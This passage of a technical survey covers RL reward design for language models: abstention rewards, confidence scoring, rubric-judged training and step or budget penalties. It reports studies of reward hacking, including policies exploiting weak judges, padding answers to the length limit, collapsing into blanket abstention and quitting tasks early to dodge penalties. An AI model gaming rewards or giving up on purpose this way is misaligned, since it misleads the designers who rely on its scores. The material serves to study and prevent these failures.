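Gao and colleagues try to avoid the trap by making the reward for abstaining depend on whether any rollout in the group is correct. If at least one is, correct answers get 1, and abstentions and wrong answers both get −1. If none is, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1. Their method, KARL, also has two stages. In the first, half the questions use this adaptive reward and the other half use an accuracy reward, which produces no update from groups with only wrong answers and abstentions. In the second, all questions use the adaptive reward.

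The adaptive reward favours answering more often than the fixed one does. If the other seven rollouts in a group all answer, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the model's chance of being right is below about 20%. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions show how much each part contributed.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
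| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 |
| Accuracy reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 12.6 |
| Fixed three-level reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 |
| Adaptive reward, one stage | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 22.0 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |

On its own, the adaptive reward did no better than the fixed one, so the improvement came from adding the first stage. When that stage used only the accuracy reward, the policy stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. The method also needs hard training questions. When Gao and colleagues trained on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, the policy abstained on only 0.5% of test questions and answered 51.0% incorrectly.

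KARL scored higher than the fixed reward on the measure in the last column for seven of eight combinations of model and test set. On the eighth, Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, KARL scored 2.1 and the fixed reward scored 6.8. Gao and colleagues report that KARL scored higher there too, but they used their own reliability score, which penalises heavy abstention more.

*TIAR* (2026) leaves the rewards unchanged and adds s(1 − 2a) to the advantage of each abstention, where a is the share of correct answers among the rollouts that answered and s sets the strength of the adjustment. With s = 0.5, an abstention's advantage falls by 0.25 if three quarters of the answers are correct and rises by 0.25 if only one quarter are. If every rollout abstains, no adjustment is made, so the method cannot reverse a complete collapse into abstention.

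Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained agents that search Wikipedia before they answer. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so an agent maximises its expected reward by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is lower than the reward for abstaining. With that reward fixed at 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 99.9% of questions, although it answered 49.3% correctly when trained with no reward for abstaining. The cause is probably the way GRPO scales rewards within each group of responses. In a group with no correct answer, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining gives the same advantages as a reward of 1. Such groups are likely early in training, because an agent that has not yet learned to search often fails.

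Their method, AWA-RL, first estimates the chance p that a model without abstention training answers each question correctly. The reward for abstaining is then

1 − p^γ

where γ, which they call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, the reward is 0.13 for a question with p = 0.5 and 0.45 for one with p = 0.05. AWA-RL also lowers the reward, if necessary below zero, when the policy abstains more often than these estimates predict. A policy that starts to abstain on everything therefore loses its incentive to continue, unlike under a fixed reward.

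Starting from the untrained model, this version abstained on 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% correctly. First training the agent on 5,000 examples from a stronger model gave the best results and also prevented the collapse under fixed rewards.

| Reward for abstaining, after this first training | Correct, all questions | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
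| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

Compared with a fixed reward of 0.2, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 gave 4.1 points more correct answers and was slightly more accurate when it answered. The advantage is smaller when high accuracy is the goal, since a fixed reward of 0.6 gave 43.8% correct answers with 75.0% accuracy when answering, close to the last row. Zhang and colleagues tested only one model, so other models may need a different γ.

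### Scoring a stated confidence

Che and colleagues remove abstention from training. The policy answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the reward is

α × y + 1 − (y − c)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which rewards the policy most on average when its stated confidence matches its real chance of being right. After training, the operator chooses a threshold and replaces answers below it with "I don't know".

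The weight α on correctness removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. With α = 0, a policy that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 gets an average reward of 0.79, but it could get 1 by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting 0. With α = 2, genuine attempts get an average of 1.39, while deliberate mistakes still get 1. Che and colleagues prove that for any α above 1, the expected reward rises with accuracy at every level of accuracy.

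With α = 2, the share of questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered after thresholding rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. These models learned from the same mixture of questions that had made the other policies stop answering. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions and reached 94% accuracy. A small added component read the confidence from the models' internal state, so the experiments do not show that a model would learn to state its confidence equally well in words.

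A designer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) found that, on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, such a selector showed more answers than a calibrated confidence filter and had a lower error rate. The study did not find reliable abstention across datasets.

### Training for a confidence target

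A fixed penalty sets the same confidence threshold for every user. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, train one model to follow a confidence target in the prompt, such as "answer only if you are at least 90% sure". For a target t, they set the penalty λ to t/(1 − t), so a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

An earlier method called ERT used the same rewards with GRPO, but its policy abstained equally often regardless of the target. He et al. attribute this to GRPO's division of advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.11 or 9. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these groups are rare.

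The paper's method, RLEC, therefore subtracts the group mean but does not divide. Without the division, prompts with high targets produce very large updates, so RLEC multiplies all rewards for a prompt by (1 − t)^b, which leaves the threshold unchanged. The exponent b rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the penalties are strong at first and milder later. With b fixed at 0, abstention rates fluctuated sharply, and with b fixed at 1, the target again had no effect on the policy.

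Averaged over eight benchmarks, raising the target accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, about 9 points short of the 0.9 target.

He and colleagues also compared RLEC with an accuracy reward and with RLCR, which scores stated confidence using the formula above with α = 1. In the table, the shortfall is how far accuracy fell below the target, averaged over all targets, counting each target the model met as zero. The net score gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Both measures are calculated over all the test questions pooled together.

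| Model and training | Accuracy when forced to answer | Shortfall, in points | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, accuracy reward | 58.2% | 4.9 | 0.167 |
| 4 billion, RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 | 0.235 |
| 4 billion, RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 | 0.214 |
| 30 billion, accuracy reward | 64.0% | 4.5 | 0.195 |
| 30 billion, RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 | 0.236 |
| 30 billion, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 | 0.261 |

Both methods had a better net score than the accuracy reward and lost almost no ability to answer. RLEC kept closest to the targets, but RLCR had the better net score with the smaller model. RLEC also allowed finer control on competition mathematics. It responded to targets 0.01 apart, while RLCR stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1.

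RLEC failed on obscure facts, which the pooled figures don't show. On SimpleQA-Verified, where the larger model answered only about 8% of questions correctly when forced to answer, RLEC's shortfall was still 36.8 points, barely below the 37.2 points for the accuracy reward. Its net score improved from −0.309 to −0.132, but the model would have scored higher, at zero, by abstaining on every question.

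## Checking whether the model learned quality or padding

To see what a penalty for wrong answers has taught a policy, researchers can count its correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Open-ended answers do not allow such a count. If their rubric score rises, they may really have improved. But the policy may also have learned to win credit that the judge should not give, or to add more of what the rubric lists while the rest of the answer gets worse. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without the improvement that the designer wanted. Four checks help to detect them:

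- Score the answers with a stronger judge than the one used in training.
- Ask a judge that cannot see the rubric whether the trained model's answer is better than the untrained model's.
- Score presence-based and absence-based criteria separately.
- Track the length of the answers.

### Scoring the answers with a stronger judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), changing nothing else. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific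 ones. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in each subject.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

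With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies did no better with the weak judge. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Part of this rise may come from the judge's random mistakes rather than from the policy exploiting them. Once a policy stops improving, it earns few genuine new credits, so random mistakes make up more of the total. But the medical policy trained with the weak judge also later got worse on HealthBench, an outside test. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%.

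The two judges are closer in accuracy than these results suggest. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with medical experts, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B 80.2, about the same as the panel members. A modest difference in accuracy can therefore have a large effect, because training gives the policy many chances to find a judge's mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 undeserved credits by type. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer implied but did not state, or stated without the required support. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, with the three types in nearly the same proportions. Mehta and colleagues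 recommend splitting compound criteria, which might prevent some mistakes of the first type.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and rescored its answers every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. On the hardest HealthBench questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

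The change over time is more informative than the gap between the judges. A judge that is always too strict by the same amount gives lower scores, but its scores still rise when the answers improve, so constant strictness cannot explain why one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. A judge whose mistakes depend on the style of the answers could still produce this pattern, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers. Late in training, every scientific answer ran to the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

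Their remedy is to score each group of answers on a random part of the rubric, chosen anew at every step, so that no single trick raises the score every time. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the HealthBench questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA. But ordinary training had peaked at 31.2% and 67.5%, so using the stronger judge to decide when to stop it would have worked better than training to the end with the random rubrics.

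Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, Tyagi and colleagues' method of moving weight to criteria on which the policy's answers differ. Late in training, the policy trained with POW3R scored 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for unchanged weights, and received slightly more undeserved credit. Criteria on which answers differ may be those the policy is just learning to exploit. The best score during training with POW3R, 31.0%, was almost the same as with unchanged weights, so this result applies to long training and does not contradict the gains that Tyagi and colleagues found.

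Running a strong judge throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that needs no judge. They let the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of each run, so it wasn't useful for deciding when to stop training.

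### Asking a judge that has no rubric

A stronger judge with the same rubric cannot detect faults that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the panel compare the untrained model with the medical policy trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. The panel also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

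| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness, which the rubrics reward most directly, improved. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the fall in the overall rating from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

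The comparison instructions favour conciseness. They list it among the five qualities and tell the judge to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. A judge who valued thoroughness more might have preferred the trained policy more often. But the instructions less easily explain the policy's lower rating for relevance, and all three panel members also rated it lower for factual correctness.

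The same policy did less badly on HealthBench questions. Among prompts where the panel reached a majority both with and without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 57% when judging without the rubric and the trained policy on 68% when judging with it. A HealthBench score can therefore rise while a judge without the rubric sees no improvement. This makes the score a crude measure for experiments that relied on it alone, such as the pitfall ablation of Gunjal and colleagues.

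Judging without a rubric also misses some faults. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in the reward to see whether Qwen3-4B would exploit them. One judge scored the answer normally, and another added 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight experiments, the total reward kept rising while the normal score levelled off or fell. Training on HealthBench with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's test score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

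When Wang and colleagues trained on instruction following instead, the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7. Yet on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers to general requests, the same policy scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same tricks. A comparison without a rubric is therefore more useful when it uses the kind of question used in training and gives the judge clear instructions about what counts as quality.

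Some judges favour longer answers, which can also bias comparisons. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) deals with this by using a length-adjusted Arena-Hard score and having a second judge compare the same answers. But a general preference for long answers cannot explain the medical result of Mahmoud and colleagues, because the longer answers lost in that comparison.

### Counting what was added and what was avoided

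To find out why the rubric and the judges that graded without it disagreed, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts as presence-based or absence-based. A few fitted neither type. The table shows each type's share of the rubrics' total weight, and the weighted share of that type's criteria that the policy met before and after training with the strong judge.

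| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and topics to include | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Safety disclaimers to include | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| No errors or contradictions | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Particular things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
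| **All absence-based** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose by 14.9 points, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell by 2.0 points. The total score still rose from 29.2% to 42.7% because the absence-based criteria have little weight. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can attach to almost any medical answer. Specific faults, such as made-up eligibility rules for a treatment, became more common.

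No criterion in this training data has a negative weight. The rubrics word faults as things to avoid ("does not fabricate any eligibility criteria") and give points for avoiding them. Under GRPO, rewarding the absence of a fault has the same effect as an equal penalty for the fault, so the wording alone does not explain the result. But the rubrics had few criteria of this kind, with low weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about rubrics with many heavy penalties. HealthBench does contain penalties, and absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of its weight. When Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same policy on HealthBench, the share of presence-based criteria it met rose from 40.6% to 49.3%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met barely changed, from 71.2% to 70.9%. However, they used HealthBench only for testing, not for training.

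Answers to the medical prompts grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt's answers at eight points in training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting absence-based criteria was unrelated to length. Answers that met more presence-based criteria also contained more incorrect claims (0.20), but incorrect claims did not make up a larger share of all claims (−0.01). The longer answers seem to have contained more mistakes mostly because they contained more claims.

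These are only correlations. Length and the number of criteria met both rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on a rubric with a different balance of criteria, and they trained only once in each setting. They suggest trying heavier weights for some categories and additional negative criteria next. Length alone is also a poor measure of quality. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, much shorter answers were hardly more appropriate.

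### Giving the absence-based criteria more weight

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu and colleagues ran the experiment with heavier weights. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical questions, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the training judge. They then had GPT-5.4 compare the trained and untrained models without a rubric, using the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues.

Training on ordinary rubric coverage raised the average answer length from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and the trained policy won only 3.1% of comparisons with the untrained model. When a user asked whether allergies could cause a cough, the policy gave a reasonable answer and signed off as "Qwen". It then repeatedly started again with a more detailed version of the same answer. Training limited answers to 2,000 tokens, roughly 9,000 characters of English, so many probably continued until they reached the limit.

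In the run with heavier weights, the judge chose how much to raise the weights for each answer, to keep padding from being rewarded. This barely helped. The policy won 8.5% of comparisons on RubricHub questions, and its answers were still 9,106 characters long. On HealthBench questions it won 6.3%, compared with 7.1% for ordinary coverage.

### How FORK scores every sentence

Ryu and colleagues' own method, FORK, keeps the coverage score and adds a measure of how much of the answer deserves to be there. The judge first splits the answer into sentences, leaving out greetings and headings, and then works in four steps:

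1. It decides which criteria the answer meets and which sentences address each of them. Every criterion that the answer meets provides one point of credit, shared equally among those sentences.
2. It adds up each sentence's credit and chooses a threshold for the whole answer. Sentences that reach the threshold count as necessary, unless they repeat an earlier one.
3. It checks whether each sentence is factually correct.
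4. It calculates precision, which is the share of all sentences that are both necessary and correct.

The reward combines precision with coverage:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage)

With β = 1, this is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. A larger β gives more weight to coverage.

Suppose the overdose rubric has four equally weighted criteria, and a padded ten-sentence answer meets all four. The judge sets the threshold at 0.5.

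| Sentence | Credit | Necessary | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Names naloxone | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Explains how it works | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Tells the reader to call an ambulance | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Repeats that advice | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| 5. Warns that naloxone can wear off before the opioid | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Says that flumazenil works just as well | 0 | No | No |
| 7–10. Recount the history of the drug | 0 | No | Yes |

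Four of the ten sentences are both necessary and correct, so precision is 0.4. Coverage is 1, and with β = 1 the reward is 2 × 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 + 1) = 0.57. A second answer consists only of the first three sentences. Its precision is 1, its coverage is 0.75, and its reward is 0.86. Coverage alone would rank the padded answer first, while FORK ranks the short one first. (The short answer lacks the warning about naloxone wearing off, so a designer who considers that essential would have to give it more weight.)

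FORK checks necessity as well as correctness because a policy can pad an answer with true statements. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses an earlier reward that counts claims. Its first term is F/(T + 1), where T is the number of claims and F is the number supported by evidence. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 gets 0.82, and one with 45 out of 50 gets 0.88, although 90% of the claims are supported in both. A second term gives more points for more supported claims, and a third gives points if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's.

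In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward of this form, and 36% of its biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant to the request. Their run was only a tenth as long as the original, so it does not show how much padding full training would produce. Common tests of factuality also give credit for irrelevant claims. When Amatya and colleagues excluded these claims, measured precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers.

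### What FORK improved

The next table compares the medical policies. "Two general criteria" adds two criteria to ordinary coverage, that every part of the answer must be necessary and every claim must be correct. "Overall preference" uses no rubric score. It rewards an answer if the judge prefers it to the untrained model's answer after considering coverage, necessity and correctness together.

| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Characters | Wins, RubricHub | Wins, HealthBench |
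|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – | – |
| Ordinary coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

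FORK won 68.0% of comparisons with the untrained model and kept most of the gain in coverage. The paper's abstract gives 10.6% as the win rate for the original coverage reward, but that figure is for OnlineRubrics, which adds criteria during training. The original coverage reward won 3.1%, so FORK's improvement over it is larger than the one in the abstract.

FORK's answers were better than the untrained model's mainly because they were rated more complete (5.73, up from 4.83) and safer (6.06, up from 5.46). They were less concise, and their factual correctness did not improve (4.81, compared with 4.90 for the untrained model). FORK therefore prevented most of the damage that coverage training does to correctness.

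With β = 1.25, FORK also did better on absence-based criteria, meeting 42.9% of them, compared with 40.4% for the untrained model and 37.2% for ordinary coverage. It met 34.9% of the presence-based criteria, almost matching ordinary coverage at 35.3%.

FORK's advantage was smaller in science, where coverage training had done less harm. Ordinary coverage won 38.6% of comparisons and FORK won 61.5%. Ryu and colleagues did not train any policy on an accuracy reward, so these results show only that FORK improves on the untrained model and on other rubric rewards.

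The comparison somewhat favours FORK, because its instructions ask about correctness and unnecessary content, both of which FORK's reward takes into account. But FORK also won 84.8% of comparisons on RubricHub questions with differently worded instructions from another research group, so its lead over the untrained model does not depend on one prompt. Necessity is also harder to judge than correctness. On a sample of 40 answers, the training judge's verdicts correlated with those of stronger models at 0.53 for necessity and 0.70 for correctness. The credit system improves on simply asking the judge. When Ryu and colleagues deleted the 40% of sentences that the credit system ranked as least necessary, coverage hardly fell.

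### Why heavier penalties for listed faults did not help

One explanation is that a writer can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every repetition, digression or false claim that a policy might produce. Giving more weight to the listed faults does nothing to discourage the unlisted ones. FORK needs no list of faults, because every unnecessary or incorrect sentence lowers precision.

The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. The most relevant evidence is from two variants of FORK, which also check every sentence for correctness but judge necessity differently. One uses a list of faults written for each prompt before training, and it won 20.7% of comparisons. The other asks the judge whether each sentence is necessary, and it won 44.0%. This suggests that a general question catches more padding than a list. But with the other group's instructions, the list did better on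 RubricHub questions, at 88.6% compared with 84.6% for the general question.

Two other runs show that checking for every kind of fault is not enough by itself, and that it can be done without scoring each sentence. The two general criteria cover any unnecessary or incorrect statement, but training on them gave a win rate of only 4.3%. They apply to the whole answer, so a long answer fails them whether it has one superfluous sentence or fifty, whereas FORK's precision rises with each superfluous sentence the policy leaves out. The reward for overall preference does not score separate sentences either, but its win rate was 65.4%, nearly as high as FORK's, though with lower coverage.

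The run with heavier weights was also an imperfect test of penalties, for several reasons:

- Absence-based criteria started with 8.6% of the weight. Even if the judge tripled all of them, their share would rise only to about 22%. Ryu and colleagues do not report how large the increases were.
- The judge chose the weights separately for each answer, so two answers to the same prompt could face different penalties for the same fault. This adds noise to the comparison within a group.
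- A criterion that both required and prohibited something counted as absence-based. Raising its weight also raised the reward for including the required content.
- Ryu and colleagues do not report how often this policy committed the listed faults. It may have avoided them more often and lost the comparisons because of other padding, as the explanation predicts, or the heavier weights may not have changed its behaviour at all.

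Unlike FORK, listed penalties can also reflect how serious a fault is. Suppose the short overdose answer gains a fourth sentence saying that the person can safely stay alone after one dose. Precision falls from 1 to 0.75, and the reward from 0.86 to 0.75. A harmless sentence about the history of naloxone would lower the reward by the same amount. In a longer answer, the dangerous sentence would lower the reward less, since it would be a smaller share of the text. A designer could combine FORK with a heavy penalty or a veto for the few faults that are dangerous and easy to name, but Ryu and colleagues did not test this.

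## When the model avoids the penalty instead of the fault

A penalty lowers the reward for a fault, so training favours any behaviour that avoids the penalty, even if it is no better than the fault. Policies that lost points for wrong answers sometimes stopped answering. Similarly, an agent that loses points for every step can give up early, and one that loses points for unsafe actions can stop acting. Designers can catch many of these outcomes before training by listing the easiest ways to avoid each penalty and scoring them by hand.

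### Scoring the escape routes by hand

Suppose an answer to the overdose question gets 1 point for naming naloxone and loses 0.5 for claiming that the person can safely stay alone after one dose. Answer D includes this claim, and the policy could avoid the penalty in several ways.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| D, unchanged | 0.5 |
| Replaces the claim with advice to stay with the person | 1 |
| Deletes the claim and gives no advice about what to do after the dose | 1 |
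| Declines to answer | 0 |

Deleting the claim gets the same reward as correcting it, and it is easier because the policy does not need to know the right advice. The policy will therefore probably learn to leave the subject out. Omitting the advice is better than giving dangerous, false advice, but a designer who wants the policy to cover the subject has to add a bonus for correct advice. Declining to answer scores lower than the original answer, so this penalty gives the policy no reason to refuse, but with a penalty above 1, declining would score higher.

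The scores should reflect what the policy can do now. If only one in five of its attempted corrections succeeds, the designer should use the average score across attempts, not the score of a perfect answer.

### When every step has a cost

A small penalty per step is meant to discourage wasted actions. Suppose an agent loses 0.05 for each step and earns 1 for completing its task. Partway through, it has a 20% chance of completing the task after ten more steps.

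1. The agent has already paid for its earlier steps, so they do not affect the comparison.
2. If it stops now, it gains and loses nothing more, so stopping is worth 0.
3. If it continues, ten steps cost 0.5, and a 20% chance of earning 1 is worth 0.2. Continuing is worth 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

Stopping is the better choice. Continuing would be better only if the chance of success were above 50% or the penalty for each step were below 0.02.

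Under GRPO, this incentive affects the policy update. Suppose eight rollouts reach this point, one stops and seven continue. The one that stops gets a positive advantage unless at least four of the others succeed, which happens about 3% of the time. If all seven fail, the one that stops gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. As with small bonuses, a smaller penalty would not change these advantages.

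Step penalties are therefore most dangerous early in training, when an agent rarely succeeds. One remedy is to subtract the penalty only from successful rollouts, so that failed ones lose nothing. If the agent in the example has already taken four steps, success after ten more would earn 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Continuing is then worth 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which is more than stopping, and short solutions still earn more than long ones. The total penalty also needs a limit below 1, because otherwise a 20-step solution would earn nothing.

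### Penalising both overspending and giving up

Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) had to deal with this problem in ACTS, the system described in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*. A 4-billion-parameter controller steers a separate reasoning model, which stays unchanged during training. At each step, the controller receives the remaining token budget, chooses a strategy such as planning, checking or concluding, and writes the opening words of the next step. If the reward penalised only exceeding the budget, the controller could avoid the penalty by concluding before the reasoning model had solved the problem.

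ACTS therefore also penalises wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused:

- reward for a correct answer = 1 + α × min(b, 0)
- reward for a wrong answer = −α × |b|

Here b is the remaining share of the budget, which is negative once the budget is exceeded, and α is 0.5 in the experiments. Correct answers have no minimum length. Deviations from the budget of up to about 10% carry no penalty.

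Suppose the reasoning model has used 30% of the budget without solving the problem. If it continues, it will overspend by 40% and has a 10% chance of a correct answer. After that overspend, a correct answer is worth 0.8 and a wrong one −0.2, so continuing is worth 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.10 on average. If only overspending carried a penalty, stopping with a wrong answer would be worth 0, so the controller would learn to stop. With the second penalty, stopping is worth −0.35, so continuing is better.

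Xia and colleagues tested both versions on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The controller had learned from examples before reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Token budget | Before reinforcement learning | Penalty for overspending only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,499 | 31.3% (3,248) | 31.3% (3,033) | 29.3% (3,366) |
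| 4,998 | 38.0% (5,403) | 38.0% (4,549) | 42.7% (5,451) |
| 7,498 | 52.0% (7,238) | 42.7% (5,463) | 51.3% (6,711) |
| 9,997 | 56.7% (8,693) | 46.7% (5,550) | 60.0% (8,200) |
| 12,497 | 59.3% (10,174) | 42.0% (5,814) | 58.0% (10,012) |

With only the penalty for exceeding the token budget, token use levelled off below 6,000 however large the budget was. At the three largest budgets, accuracy was 9 to 17 points lower than before reinforcement learning. Adding the second penalty removed this drop, but accuracy stayed close to its starting level. The test has only 30 problems, with five attempts at each, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

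The controller could also avoid the second penalty. A wrong answer that uses exactly the whole budget gets 0, so the controller could avoid both penalties by filling the budget on problems that the reasoning model cannot solve. At the larger budgets, it left about a fifth of the tokens unused on average, so it did not do this on every problem.

### Ten ways to enforce an agent's budget

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compared ten rewards that penalise or prevent overspending. They trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on tasks that required writing code for simulated apps (AppWorld), with a budget of steps, tokens or app calls. They also trained the models on a text-based grid world (BabyAI), with a budget of turns. The prompt stated the total budget, and the agent saw the remaining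 budget after every turn. Within each setting, the training runs differed only in the reward, except that one run also cut the agent off at the limit.

The next table shows the reward each rule gives for a solved and an unsolved task when the agent uses 80% or 140% of its budget. The last column is the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of tasks the agent solved within budget and the best result of any method at that budget. Smaller gaps are better.

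| Rule (name in the paper) | Solved, 80% | Solved, 140% | Unsolved, 80% | Unsolved, 140% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned fixed penalty up to 0.5, plus a linear one (Dual) | 1 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0 | −0.7 to −0.2 | 2.92 |
| Zero for overspending (Gate) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear cost from the first action (Linear-Cost) | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 3.75 |
| Smooth penalty above the limit (Sigmoid-Gate) | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.38 | 3.82 |
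| Smooth penalty from the start (Sigmoid) | 0.6 | 0.31 | −0.4 | −0.69 | 4.31 |
| Success worth less the later it comes (Exp-Mag) | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 4.32 |
| −1 for overspending (Gate-Neg) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Learned fixed penalty up to 1 (Rate) | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 to 0 | 7.46 |
| Cut off at the limit (Trunc) | 1 | – | 0 | – | 7.56 |
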